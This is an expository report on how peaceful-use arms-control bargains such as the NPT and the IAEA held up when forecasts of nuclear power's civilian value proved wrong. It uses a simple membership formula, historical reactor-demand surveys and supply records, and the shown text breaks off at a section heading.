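# How arms-control bargains fare when forecasts of civilian value prove wrong

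## What states trade when they accept limits on a technology

In a peaceful-use bargain, states accept limits on the military use of a technology in return for a promise of help with its civilian use. The best-known example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Most of its members promised never to build or acquire nuclear weapons, and the members that already had nuclear technology promised to share its peaceful uses, such as reactors that generate electricity. "Restraint" here means what a state gives up under such a bargain, which may be the weapon, the option to build one later, or a sensitive activity that would bring a weapon within reach. Suppliers are the states that hold the technology and promise to share it, and recipients are the states that receive this promise.

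These bargains exist because much technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma, in which states want to curb costly military competition over a technology without losing its valuable civilian uses. One way out is to ban the weapon and offer help with the civilian uses in return. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reviews five security agreements for lessons on governing AI and finds this method at two international bodies. One is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear uses and check that they stay peaceful, and the other oversees the chemical weapons ban. The paper identifies what agreements offer, but it is harder to tell whether states join because of the offer. That depends on what the help is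 worth to them.

When a treaty limiting a technology opens for signature, nobody knows what the technology's civilian uses will be worth. A government weighing the NPT in 1968 knew roughly what a nuclear bomb could do, because two cities had each been destroyed by one. The civilian uses lay mostly in the future, so the government had to guess what reactors and other peaceful uses would be worth to it over several decades, and then sign a ban that took effect at once. The treaty doesn't state this civilian value as a number, but the value of its promise to share the technology depends on it.

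### How the nuclear bargain acquired a price

The earliest version of the nuclear nonproliferation bargain offered no compensation to states that gave up the option of nuclear weapons. From 1958 Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, urged the United Nations to stop the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. The nuclear states would keep control of their weapons, and everyone else would agree not to acquire any and would accept inspection. The analyst Henry Sokolski stresses in *What Does the History of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Tell Us* that the proposal included nothing more. Aiken thought that each new nuclear power raised the odds of an accident, or of a small country dragging the large ones into war, so armed and unarmed states alike would gain from stopping the spread and nobody would need compensation. NuclearPolicy101's *International Nuclear Controls* (2021), a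 set of lecture notes, adds that he had little patience with demands for it.

In 1961 Sweden proposed asking governments on what conditions they would renounce nuclear weapons. Sixty-two replied, and most wanted their neighbours, or their whole region, to do the same. According to Sokolski, the question changed the debate because it implied that a state would acquire nuclear weapons unless others met its conditions. From mid-1965 negotiators assumed that states had a right to the bomb and argued about what they should get for not exercising that right. That same year the UN General Assembly set out five principles for a non-proliferation treaty, the second of which called for an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. Shaker, a member of Egypt's delegation to the talks, analyses the treaty principle by principle in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980),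 and treats the peaceful uses of nuclear energy as part of that balance.

Six articles of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, in the text kept by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), are relevant here. The treaty defines a "nuclear-weapon state" as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.

- Article II: states without nuclear weapons undertake not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them, or any other nuclear explosive device, and not to seek help in making them.
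- Article III: the same states accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons, on all their peaceful nuclear activities.
- Article IV: every party keeps an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for it.
- Article V: states without nuclear weapons are to get any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, at a charge that leaves out the cost of research and development.
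- Article VI: all parties undertake to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament.
- Article X: a party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, and a conference after twenty-five years decides how long the treaty will last (in 1995 it chose indefinitely).

In this exchange, Article II is much more precise than Article IV. Article II is a flat prohibition, binding from the first day. Article IV specifies no quantity, date or supplier, so a state that signed got a claim to some share of benefits whose total was unknown. Sokolski reports that Spain and Mexico tried and failed to write a firmer duty to supply into the text.

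Many governments expected the civilian benefits of nuclear technology to be enormous. Brazil's delegate spoke of "boundless prospects in the field of peaceful activities", including nuclear explosives for civil engineering. West Germany's foreign minister looked forward to a new generation of reactors. Sokolski warns against explaining this optimism entirely by states keeping a weapons option open under a civilian label, though that may account for some of it, since Brazil and India were both doing so at the time. The evidence supports his warning. The United States had been promoting the same technologies, and Nigeria, Mexico and Ethiopia, which had no nuclear programmes, pressed for them just as hard.

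### Five related agreements

The NPT had a forerunner, and other treaties of its period follow a similar pattern.

The American Atoms for Peace programme began when Eisenhower (1953), in *Atoms for Peace*, proposed to the UN that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and fissionable material to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and above all electricity. The Outer Space Treaty (*Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*), signed in January 1967, commits its parties to keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit and to explore space for the benefit of all countries. The Moon Agreement, which opened for signature in December 1979 (NTI, *Moon Agreement*), made the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, which in law means that they belong to no state and their proceeds are to be shared. The Biological Weapons Convention (*Convention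 on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling*, 1972) bans biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification, and its Article X repeats the NPT's promise of the "fullest possible exchange" almost word for word.

The fifth is the regime for the deep seabed, in Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982, which applies the common-heritage principle to minerals on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction and sets up an international authority to manage them. This is not arms control. No state gives up a weapon under it. It belongs in the comparison because its members rewrote the sharing terms after a forecast failed, which happens less often than one might expect. The negotiators had expected commercial mining fairly soon. By 1990, as the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* records, its prospects "had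 receded into the next century". The *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) then released states from, among other things, their duty to pay for a mine site that an international enterprise would run. (The failed forecast was one cause among several. Industrial countries had disliked the terms from the start, and opinion had swung towards markets.)

### Four ways for the forecast to be wrong

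"The forecast was wrong" can mean several things, and they do different damage.

A technology's civilian value can turn out lower than forecast. Peaceful nuclear explosions are a clear example, since few governments, if any, now expect an economic return from them. A state that accepted limits in exchange for such benefits has received very little, and it may want to be released from those limits.

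A technology's civilian value can also turn out higher than forecast, as it did with biotechnology after 1972. This is usually good for the world, but it can strain the bargain. A rule that cost nothing when the forbidden activity had no commercial use becomes expensive to follow, and suppliers who promised to share a technology of modest value find that they must share a valuable one.

Civilian value can arrive later than forecast. Carrera, Daniel and colleagues report in *Mineral resources*, a chapter of the UN's ocean assessment, that commercial exploitation of deep-sea minerals has yet to begin, decades after states agreed how to divide the proceeds. Late value differs from low value because it may still arrive, so states can't yet say that the promise failed, even though they can't collect on it. The *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* tries to avoid this problem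 by requiring its parties to set up a sharing system only when mining is "about to become feasible".

Finally, the value can arrive in a different form from the one forecast. Eisenhower's special purpose for atomic energy was abundant electricity for "power-starved areas", but many poorer countries have benefited from nuclear technology mainly in hospitals and on farms. Even if the total value matches the forecast, a different form often means different suppliers, different beneficiaries, and different activities that ought to be monitored under the treaty.

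None of the four is the same as a broken promise. A recipient may get little because the technology turned out to be worth little or because the suppliers held it back, and it may find it hard to tell which. The two cases call for opposite remedies, since pressing suppliers to deliver more helps nobody if the technology is worthless.

### A condition for staying

A simple formula helps show which error hurts which state. The formula is this report's own, not an established model, and the numbers used below are illustrative.

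Suppose a recipient state is deciding whether to remain in a treaty on a technology with civilian value b. If it stays, it gets security s from other states' restraint but loses a share r of b to the treaty's limits. The value of staying is then s + (1 − r)·b.

Outside the treaty the state has its military option back, worth w. It also has the civilian value, minus the part that only members can get. Let a be that share, the treaty-dependent benefit. Its position outside is w + (1 − a)·b. The state stays as long as the inside is worth at least as much as the outside, and subtracting one from the other gives:

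s − w + (a − r)·b ≥ 0

The same test determines whether the state should join. All quantities are in the same unit, whatever it is.

Strictly, s includes only the restraint by others that depends on this state's own membership. If its neighbours would stay disarmed whatever it did, it could leave and keep the security, so s would be zero. The sixty-two replies suggest that many governments saw restraint as conditional, since they offered their own renunciation in exchange for a neighbour's.

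The worth of the military option, w, varies widely between states. Tunisia told the UN that it was too poor ever to try for nuclear weapons, which puts its w near zero. For India, next door to a newly nuclear China, w was much higher.

The share a is easy to overestimate because it excludes anything a state could buy, invent or copy without joining. Article III of the NPT itself kept a down by letting members sell nuclear material and equipment to any country, including non-members, as long as the material is under safeguards.

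The term r has two sources. One is outright prohibition, such as the ban on the nuclear explosives that India and Brazil wanted to develop for civilian purposes. The other is the burden of inspection. West Germany and Japan worried that inspectors would carry off industrial secrets, so the drafters required in Article III that safeguards avoid hampering economic or technological development. In the formula, this clause is meant to lower r, while Article IV is meant to raise a.

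The condition's largest omission is verification. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is monitoring, which has to reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. A state that cannot check on its neighbours should use a lower value of s. The condition also has no symbols for alliances, prestige or the threat of sanctions, though these can be included in s and w without much distortion.

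Suppliers need a test too. A supplier keeps delivering while its own gain from other states' restraint, g, is at least as large as what it hands over, a·b:

g ≥ a·b

This assumes that the supplier loses as much by sharing as the recipient gains. That overstates the loss for scientific information, which is easy to pass on, but is about right for a subsidy. If the supplier loses only half of what the recipient gains, it can tolerate a b twice as large.

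Three cases show how the two tests work.

Suppose first that a recipient values its military option slightly more than the security it gets, so that s − w = −1. The treaty brings half of the civilian value (a = 0.5), and its limits take away a tenth (r = 0.1). With a forecast of b = 10, the sum is −1 + 0.4 × 10 = +3, and the state signs. If the technology turns out to be worth only 2, the sum is −1 + 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, and the state, which joined for the civilian benefits, is better off leaving. It breaks even at b = 2.5.

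A state that joined for security might have s − w = 2, gain little through the treaty (a = 0.1) and lose a lot to its limits (r = 0.4). At b = 2 the sum is 2 − 0.3 × 2 = +1.4, so the state stays. At b = 10 it is 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1, so the state leaves. The break-even point is a little under b = 7, so this state stays if the technology's civilian value disappoints and leaves if that value rises above the break-even point.

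The third case is a supplier whose gain is g = 6 and which has promised half of the civilian value b, so a = 0.5. If b = 10, it owes 5, which is less than it gains, so it keeps its promise. If b = 20, it owes 10, which is more than it gains, so it stops. It may do this without an announcement, by issuing licences slowly and adding new conditions to exports.

For a recipient, then, the sign of a − r decides which forecasting error is dangerous. If members gain more civilian value from the treaty than they lose to its limits, the risk lies in a low b. If they lose more than they gain, it lies in a high one. Whether the error is fatal depends on s − w:

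| | a greater than r | a less than r |
|---|---|---|
| s greater than w | stays whatever b turns out to be | leaves if b turns out too high |
| s less than w | leaves if b turns out too low | never has reason to join |

The best position for a treaty is the upper left corner, where s > w and a ≥ r. A state there stays at any value of b, because neither part of the sum can be negative. (If a and r are equal, b drops out and the decision depends on security alone.) Aiken in effect argued that s exceeds w for every country. If he was right, states had reason to join without the benefits, and a wrong forecast could do harm only where r exceeded a. If the negotiators of 1965 were right, many states were in the lower row, and keeping them in the treaty depended on a guess about reactors. Sokolski thinks that both views went into the NPT and that they contradict each other, but under the formula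 each can be true of different members.

Giving the recipient a larger share can make up for a disappointing technology, but it also makes the supplier less willing to deliver if the technology does well. With the recipient from the first case and the supplier from the third, the bargain holds when b is between 2.5, the recipient's minimum, and 12, the supplier's maximum. If a rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the recipient will accept a b as low as 1.4, but the supplier's maximum falls to 7.5, so it would refuse to deliver at the original forecast of 10.

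A delay also lowers b when b is measured at its present value. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a benefit of 10 that arrives thirty years late is worth about 2.3 today, just under the first recipient's break-even point. A delay can therefore make the bargain a loss for that state even if the technology eventually delivers everything its promoters expected. A delay helps the state in the second case, because the restrictions don't burden it until there is something to restrict.

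An error of form is awkward because it changes a and r and can leave b unchanged. Suppose the first recipient's forecast of 10 proves right, but the value comes as products that anyone can buy on the open market, so a drops from 0.5 to 0.15. The sum is now −1 + 0.05 × 10 = −0.5, and the state leaves the treaty even though the forecast was correct. Even a state in the upper left corner of the table is safe only while a and r stay the same. If it has s − w = 2 and both shares at 0.4, b has no effect on its sum. But if the valuable uses shift towards the activities that the treaty limits, and r rises to 0.7, a b of 10 is enough to make the state leave.

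## Atoms for Peace and the benefits that replaced cheap atomic power

The IAEA has lasted even though the forecast behind it proved wrong. When President Eisenhower proposed the agency to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, he expected it to distribute scarce nuclear material to countries that would soon use it to generate abundant electricity. The material proved plentiful and most of those countries never got the electricity, but the agency found other benefits to offer and its members stayed.

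### Two forecasts in one speech

Eisenhower told the General Assembly that peaceful atomic power was "no dream of the future" and was already possible. In his account, a shortage of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, was holding it back. If the world's scientists and engineers had enough of it, he argued, atomic power would rapidly come into economic use everywhere. The plan therefore depended on two forecasts being right. Fissile material had to stay scarce, so that an agency with a stock of it would have something to offer, and it had to yield electricity soon, so that the stock would be worth having.

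In 1953 it was reasonable to guess that uranium would be scarce. David Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) recounts how the United States, Britain and Canada spent several years after the war buying nearly all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc, believing that a country without uranium could not build a bomb. (Fischer helped negotiate the agency's Statute and worked there from 1957 to 1981.) The negotiators took scarcity so much for granted that they made uranium production a qualification for a regular seat on the Board of Governors, the agency's executive body. Forty years later Australia, which had a good deal of uranium but no nuclear power plants, still held such a seat.

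The forecast of abundant electricity rested on less evidence. At the end of 1952 the Soviet Union and Britain were only starting work on their first nuclear power plants, of 5 and 50 megawatts. Yet in 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". A year later the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a large UN conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that scientists would master controlled nuclear fusion within two decades.

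### How the material bank was supposed to work

Eisenhower had sketched a bank for nuclear material. The Statute, which 81 countries approved in October 1956, turned the sketch into a procedure, which Fischer describes clause by clause. It runs roughly like this:

1. A member state tells the agency how much nuclear material it is willing to provide. When the agency asks for some, the state delivers it, either to the agency or straight to another member.
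2. The agency stores and guards whatever it receives.
3. A country that wants a reactor or fuel applies to the Board, which considers whether the project is useful, feasible and safe, and takes into account the special needs of poorer regions.
4. If the Board approves, the country signs an agreement. It promises not to use the help for any military purpose, pays a charge and accepts safeguards.
5. The agency reviews the design of the plant, requires records and sends inspectors, who may go anywhere and see any data relevant to the project. It can also ask the country to deposit surplus plutonium with it. If the Board finds a violation, it reports the country to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.

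The deposits in the first step were also meant to reduce the material that the United States and the Soviet Union had for bombs, until neither had enough for a surprise knockout attack. Eisenhower cared about this at least as much as electricity.

Very little of this happened. The United States pledged 5,000 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily, and offered to match what others gave. The Soviet Union pledged 50 kg and Britain 20 kg. Meanwhile the American arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960, and the Soviet one from 50 to 1,700. The agency built no store and hired no guards, and only minute quantities of material ever reached its headquarters in Vienna.

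Fischer, in *Looking back* (1987), written for the agency's thirtieth anniversary, lists four tasks that Eisenhower had in mind for it and finds that none was likely to be achieved soon when it opened in 1957. Nobody was disarming. Competitive nuclear power was much further off than Eisenhower had imagined, and there was a glut of nuclear material, so the agency would have had few customers even with a full store. It had no safeguards and nothing to apply them to, because the material that countries did receive moved under American inspection or under none. The last task was to act as the world's clearing-house for nuclear information, but governments had already released most of it at the 1955 Geneva conference, as they competed to declassify. France even published its method of extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel.

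Fischer had spent his career at the agency and was writing in its own bulletin, so he had little reason to exaggerate the failure.

### What Europe planned and what it built

Western Europe was a fairer test of the electricity forecast than the "power-starved" regions, because it had the industry, the money and a strong motive. In November 1956, with the Suez crisis threatening oil supplies, the six governments that were about to found the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) asked three experts how much nuclear power their countries could have. *A Target for Euratom* (Armand, Etzel and Giordani, 1957) gave a figure of 15,000 megawatts by 1967, compared with about 6,000 in the governments' own plans.

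The three men started from oil and coal imports, which already met nearly a quarter of the six countries' energy needs and would double in ten years without nuclear power. They calculated that the capacity of power stations burning imported fuel would have to grow by 22,500 megawatts between the end of 1960 and the end of 1967, plus 5,000 to replace old stations, and that nuclear plants could supply a large part of this. They compared the result with Britain, which planned 6,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1965 and had an engineering industry well over half the size of the six countries'. These figures estimated what Europe could build and had reason to want, but an electricity company choosing between a reactor and an oil-fired station would also look at the price.

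The European Communities' *Specifications of reactors in service* (1967) lists sixteen reactors, some only just started up, with a combined capacity of about 2,100 megawatts, or 14 percent of the target. The national plans, which the three experts had thought too timid, were also nearly three times too high. Euratom (1967), in its quarterly bulletin, counted 2,200 megawatts under construction and 4,000 more planned, so all capacity built, begun or planned came to a little over half of what was supposed to be running. The whole world had 11,200 megawatts at the end of 1968, according to *Nuclear Energy in Western Europe*, an article in Resources.

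The forecast was also wrong about geography. Armand and colleagues thought that atomic power would compete in Europe long before it did in the United States, where electricity cost about a third less. But the first plant Fischer considers truly competitive, Oyster Creek, was American. Communauté européenne's *Resolving the Euratom crisis* (1968) reported that by late 1968 the United States had over a hundred nuclear stations on order or under construction, while the six Euratom countries had about twenty.

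None of this made the forecasters more cautious. In 1967 Hans Michaelis, a senior Euratom official, raised the minimum forecast for 1980 from 40,000 to 60,000 megawatts. He had better evidence than the experts of 1957, because builders were now quoting firm prices for large reactors, and those due to open around 1971 looked competitive with coal and oil. For rich countries, the benefits of nuclear power mainly came late. A poor country with a small grid and few engineers would have to wait much longer.

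### Isotopes in place of electricity

Countries that did want reactors and fuel mostly got them without the agency. The United States signed its first cooperation agreement of the new programme with Turkey in May 1955 and had agreements with 42 countries by the end of 1959. The Soviet Union had 26 by 1968. Congress preferred to deal directly because it could then choose who received American material and have American officials inspect it. An international agency would also have had to consider requests from Soviet allies. Buyers found the direct route simpler and no more expensive.

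Sterling Cole, a former US congressman and the agency's first director general, protested that the American agreements undercut one of its main functions, but the United States continued to make them. A few countries later bought through the agency. Mexico and Yugoslavia used it to acquire American power reactors, probably because they did not want to be seen buying from a superpower, but the agency's role was a formality.

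The agency got out of this difficulty, Fischer writes, partly by taking up two fields that its Statute does not mention: technical assistance to developing countries, and the use of radiation and radioisotopes. Radioisotopes are radioactive forms of chemical elements. Doctors use them to diagnose and treat disease, and scientists track their radiation to follow the movement of water or fertilizer, or to measure wear in a machine. The commission that prepared the agency's first programme in 1957 had expected such uses to be its mainstay until power reactors were ready, but nobody had planned for this to become permanent for most members.

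The programme began modestly, with 218 fellowships in 1958 and teams of specialists sent to find out which nuclear techniques a country could use. The teams had covered 40 countries by the end of 1959. The United States donated two mobile isotope laboratories, which toured Europe, East Asia and Latin America. Later projects were more ambitious. Agency scientists used isotopes to trace and measure groundwater in the Sahel, on the southern edge of the Sahara. When the screwworm, a fly whose larvae attack people and cattle, invaded Libya in 1988, the agency helped to wipe it out there with the sterile insect technique, which involves releasing large numbers of sterilized males so that wild females produce no young. By the mid-1990s the programme was worth about $60 million a year.

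These benefits are real, but they did not go mainly to the countries with the greatest need. Using isotopes requires laboratories and trained staff, though far fewer than a power station does. Of the 20 countries that received the most help between 1986 and 1996, the UN's development programme classed only Bangladesh and Tanzania among the least developed, and seven already had nuclear power plants. Over the period, each of the top 20 received more than $6 million, while 31 countries received less than $1 million each.

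The programme, now called technical cooperation, concentrates on health care, food and the environment. According to AllMind AI's automated summary of an IAEA report from late 2025, 452 projects were proposed for 2026–27. By the end of October the fund that pays for the programme had received €70.6 million, or 72.1 percent of its target. The implied target is about €98 million, whereas one large power reactor costs billions. Payments to the fund are voluntary, but each member is expected to pay a share. Global Affairs Canada's *International Atomic Energy Agency Technical Cooperation Fund 2026* records a payment of $3.93 million as a "voluntary assessed contribution".

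### Why the members stayed

The IAEA's survival doesn't show that states will keep an arms-control bargain when they get medical isotopes instead of cheap electricity, because the agency at first required very little of its members. According to Fischer, joining created one legal obligation, to pay a share of the agency's running costs. Members gave up no weapons, and they had to accept inspections only if they took the agency's help. In the formula for staying in a treaty, s − w + (a − r)·b, membership alone meant that w, the military option given up, and r, the burden of restrictions, were both zero, so a very small benefit was enough to keep a state in.

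The NPT was a harder test because its members did have something to give up. Technical cooperation then became part of a trade. Developing countries resented a growing budget for inspectors, so the richer members agreed to raise the technical cooperation fund's target every year and to freeze the poorer members' contributions to the cost of inspection. Suppliers could easily afford this, since fellowships and laboratory equipment cost far less than power stations. But the promise to recipients was weaker, because the agency funds inspections largely from mandatory dues and assistance largely from voluntary contributions.

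The disappointments of nuclear power did not always hurt the agency. Fischer observes that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept their distance from it while the industry was doing well, and gave it more to do after things went wrong. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 ruined the market for reactors in much of the West, but also led governments to strengthen the agency's role in nuclear safety.

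### What early exports cost

The substitute benefits were fairly harmless, but some of what suppliers exported while they waited for a market in power stations was not. Washington and Moscow competed to win friends by giving away research reactors, small machines that produce neutrons for experiments and for making isotopes. Senator John Pastore told Congress that if the Soviet Union brought atomic energy to Asia first, "we shall have lost the battle." Some research reactors ran on uranium close to bomb material. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. The United States supplied South Africa's SAFARI reactor with fuel enriched to 90 percent, about the level weapons designers prefer.

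The danger was known by 1954, when the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected that the plan would spread stocks of weapon-grade material around the world. Gerard Smith, an American diplomat, had to explain to a doubtful Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, that Molotov had the better technical advice. Smith recalled that when the Soviets asked how the United States proposed to stop the spread, the best available answer was that "ways could be found".

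India's CIRUS reactor shows how this could go wrong. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply the reactor, at Trombay near Bombay, and the United States provided its heavy water. India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, but nobody had the right to inspect it. CIRUS started up in 1960, nine years before India's first nuclear power station. It ran on natural uranium, so India did not depend on a foreign supplier of enriched fuel. In such a reactor, some of the uranium turns into plutonium, which a chemical plant can separate for use in new fuel or in a bomb. India opened such a plant at Trombay in the mid-1960s.

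India's delegates had considered inspection carefully, because they were helping to write the IAEA's rules in the same year. They opposed safeguards on natural uranium, which they considered unfair to countries without uranium of their own. They also opposed having safeguards follow nuclear material from the uranium to the plutonium made from it and onward, because a country that had once accepted help would then never be free of inspectors. They fought the clause on depositing surplus plutonium as well, which Bhabha said would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna" dominate the countries that the agency assisted. India lost most of these arguments, but it secured a phrase limiting the agency's rights to what was relevant to the project concerned.

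The outcome had little effect on CIRUS. The rules applied only to the agency's own projects and to other deals whose governments requested them. Canada had supplied the reactor directly, so the rules did not cover it. In 1974 India used plutonium from CIRUS in a nuclear explosion that it described as peaceful.

India might well have got there without Canada. It had excellent physicists and reason to fear China, and Fischer maintains that security worries, more than technology, decide which countries build the bomb. But CIRUS spared India the time and expense of developing a plutonium-producing reactor alone, in years when it had no nuclear power stations to justify one. (Later statistical studies have asked whether civilian help makes weapons more likely in general.)

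### What the suppliers got in return

Defenders of Atoms for Peace reply that secrecy had already failed. In 1946 Congress forbade sharing nuclear know-how even for industrial purposes. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, and by 1951 Norway and the Netherlands were running a research reactor that did not draw on the wartime American programme. Fischer argues that the technology would have spread anyway, so the United States could either keep trying to contain it or offer American supplies in exchange for controls that nobody else was keen on. Several European governments resisted inspection, and some were more interested in getting the bomb than in stopping its spread.

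There is good evidence that countries accepted controls in exchange for supplies. The inspection rules in the IAEA's Statute came from the United States, which had modelled them on its own bilateral agreements. Euratom adopted very similar rules because it wanted American fuel. Most of the American agreements also provided for the IAEA to take over inspections eventually, and in the 1960s most of the agency's inspection work came from requests to do so.

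The weakness of the defence is that inspections began late. The agency carried out its first in 1962, at the NORA research reactor in Norway, seven years after the agreement with Turkey, and by then CIRUS was running. The early safeguards also covered only single plants or shipments of fuel, so a country could have an inspected reactor and an uninspected one a few miles apart. Instead of asking for inspections, the Soviet Union supplied only low-enriched fuel, which is useless for a bomb without further enrichment, and required its customers to send back the used fuel with the plutonium in it. That may have been the sounder precaution, at least for countries that couldn't make fuel themselves, because fuel that had been returned no longer needed inspecting.

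In 1956 Thailand proposed, with American backing, that the Statute let any state ask the agency to inspect the state's own nuclear activities, whether or not it had received help. Some delegates thought this naive and doubted that any sensible government would volunteer. The drafting committee, working late at night, did not bother to add a way of recovering the cost of inspections. The clause turned out to matter more than the other additions to the Statute. It later became a legal basis for inspecting the NPT's non-nuclear members, and by 1987, when Fischer looked back, the agency had safeguards agreements with 96 states.

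## Access to power reactors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT placed limits on states without nuclear weapons, and in return Article IV promised them help with peaceful nuclear energy. In 1968 the most valuable help on offer seemed to be a power reactor. Most of the developing countries that joined never got one, yet nearly all have stayed in the treaty.

### What the drafters promised

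*The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, which Goldschmidt wrote while he chaired the IAEA's Board of Governors, describes two different things that governments wanted from Article IV. The least developed countries wanted a pledge of assistance. West Germany, Japan and Italy could build reactors themselves, and feared that the treaty would hold them back while the nuclear powers, which accepted no such limits, competed with them for customers. These three countries read the finished treaty as forbidding nuclear explosions and allowing everything else. In the formula for staying in a treaty, the least developed countries were trying to raise a, the share of civilian value that only members receive, and the industrial countries were trying to keep down r, the share that members lose.

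Under Atoms for Peace, a country accepted limits only in return for help. The NPT imposed permanent limits on all of a country's nuclear activities in exchange for a general promise. Goldschmidt thinks this made governments more insistent on compensation.

The promise of civilian nuclear co-operation grew stronger in some places and weaker in others during drafting. Shaker records that the draft of August 1967 gave members only a right to take part in exchanges of information. Nigeria objected that such a right means little unless somebody has a duty to supply, and proposed that members "undertake to facilitate" the exchange. Italy, which had almost no coal or oil, wanted a secure supply of nuclear fuel and equipment. The final text partly meets both requests. Mexico, which got less of what it wanted, proposed that advanced countries have a duty to contribute, according to their ability,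 to nuclear development elsewhere. Canada feared an unlimited obligation to grant every request, and Britain worried that countries would expect to get for nothing what others had worked hard to produce. The final text requires states "in a position to do so" to co-operate in contributing, which is much vaguer than Mexico's proposal. Mexico's delegate had admitted that the duty he proposed would depend in practice on the will of the nuclear powers.

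The treaty did not reserve civilian nuclear help for its members. Article IV asks for co-operation "especially" in the territories of non-nuclear members, and Shaker concludes from this wording and from American and Soviet officials' comments on it that outsiders could receive help too. At a conference of non-nuclear states in 1968, Pakistan, apparently with India in mind, proposed that suppliers give no nuclear help to a country that had neither renounced the bomb nor accepted inspection. Other delegations objected, and little of the proposal survived the votes except a line about access for students and scientists.

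The question came up again in 1975, when the treaty's members met to review it and developing countries asked for preferential treatment. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were willing to favour members in technical assistance, but not in the export or financing of reactors. The IAEA didn't want to discriminate among its own member states in technical assistance, but thought that treaty members should get cheaper loans for power plants. The conference settled on a vague compromise. The suppliers reserved for members only the benefits that cost little to provide, so members continued to have almost no advantage in access to reactors.

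### How the IAEA estimated the demand for reactors

In the early 1970s smaller developing countries complained that nobody was making reactors of a size they could use. The IAEA offered to find out how many reactors they would buy. It wrote to 23 countries, and 14 agreed to take part: Argentina, Bangladesh, Chile, Egypt, Greece, Jamaica, Mexico, Pakistan, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand, Turkey and Yugoslavia (Falls, *A Survey of Nuclear Power in Developing Countries*). The IAEA published the results in its *Market Survey for Nuclear Power* (1973).

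The staff first forecast each country's demand for electricity. They plotted consumption per head against income per head for countries around the world, and assumed that each country would move along the resulting curve as it grew richer. Several governments supplied higher forecasts, and for those countries the staff ran the analysis twice. They then calculated how much generating capacity each country would need to keep the probability of a shortfall at about 0.005, or roughly two days a year, and subtracted the capacity of the dams it already planned to build. Fossil-fuel or nuclear power stations would have to supply the rest.

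To choose between the two, the IAEA used a computer program called the Wien Automatic System Planning Package, or WASP. It added up the cost of building and running different combinations of plants until 2000, discounted to January 1973 at 8 percent a year, to find the cheapest. The staff also checked whether each country's grid would remain stable if a large unit suddenly stopped.

The survey projected that the 14 countries would add 52,200 to 62,100 megawatts of nuclear capacity in 1980–89, almost three quarters of all their new thermal capacity. About 3,200 to 3,500 megawatts would be in small reactors, 24,600 to 27,600 in 600-megawatt units, and 24,400 to 31,000 in units of 800 to 1,000 megawatts. At the time of the survey, only eight developing countries had reactors running or under construction, with a combined capacity of 5,200 megawatts.

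The staff knew that their forecast depended heavily on oil prices. Their main case assumed that oil prices would rise 2 percent a year relative to those of other goods. Without that rise, the projected market for small reactors disappeared and the market for 600-megawatt units fell to between 10,200 and 10,800 megawatts. The market for the largest units barely changed, because nuclear power would be cheaper either way on a grid big enough to take one.

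The survey's projections proved far too high, even though the price of oil quadrupled within months, which was far more favourable to reactors than anything the IAEA had tested. The 14 countries connected eleven reactors to their grids in the 1980s, with a capacity of about 9,000 megawatts, less than a fifth of the lower projection. South Korea built eight of the eleven and came fairly close to its projection, with 7,000 megawatts out of 8,800. Mexico was projected to have 14,800 megawatts but connected a single reactor of about 650. Nine of the 14 countries generated no nuclear electricity before the end of the century. One of these, the Philippines, finished a reactor but never loaded the fuel.

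Four years after the survey, the IAEA's *Nuclear Power in Developing Countries* (1977) forecast that by 2000 developing countries would have 293 to 437 gigawatts of nuclear capacity (a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts) and the world, excluding mainland China, would have 1,403 to 2,227. The forecast for developing countries was already about half the agency's 1974 estimate. In 2000 the world had about 350 gigawatts. The developing countries on the agency's list had about 37, an eighth of the lower forecast, and a third of that was in South Korea. Today the world has a little under 400 gigawatts and the listed countries have roughly 55. China, which wasn't on the list, has built about as much as those countries combined.

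The national plans that governments presented in 1977 fared even worse:

| | Planned for 2000 (megawatts) | Running in 2000 (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 75,000 | about 1,900 |
| India | 20,000 | about 2,500 |
| Pakistan | 16,000 | about 425 |
| Hungary | 12,000–14,000 | about 1,800 |
| Egypt | 6,600 | none |
| Philippines | 3,900 | none |

### Why the forecasts were so high

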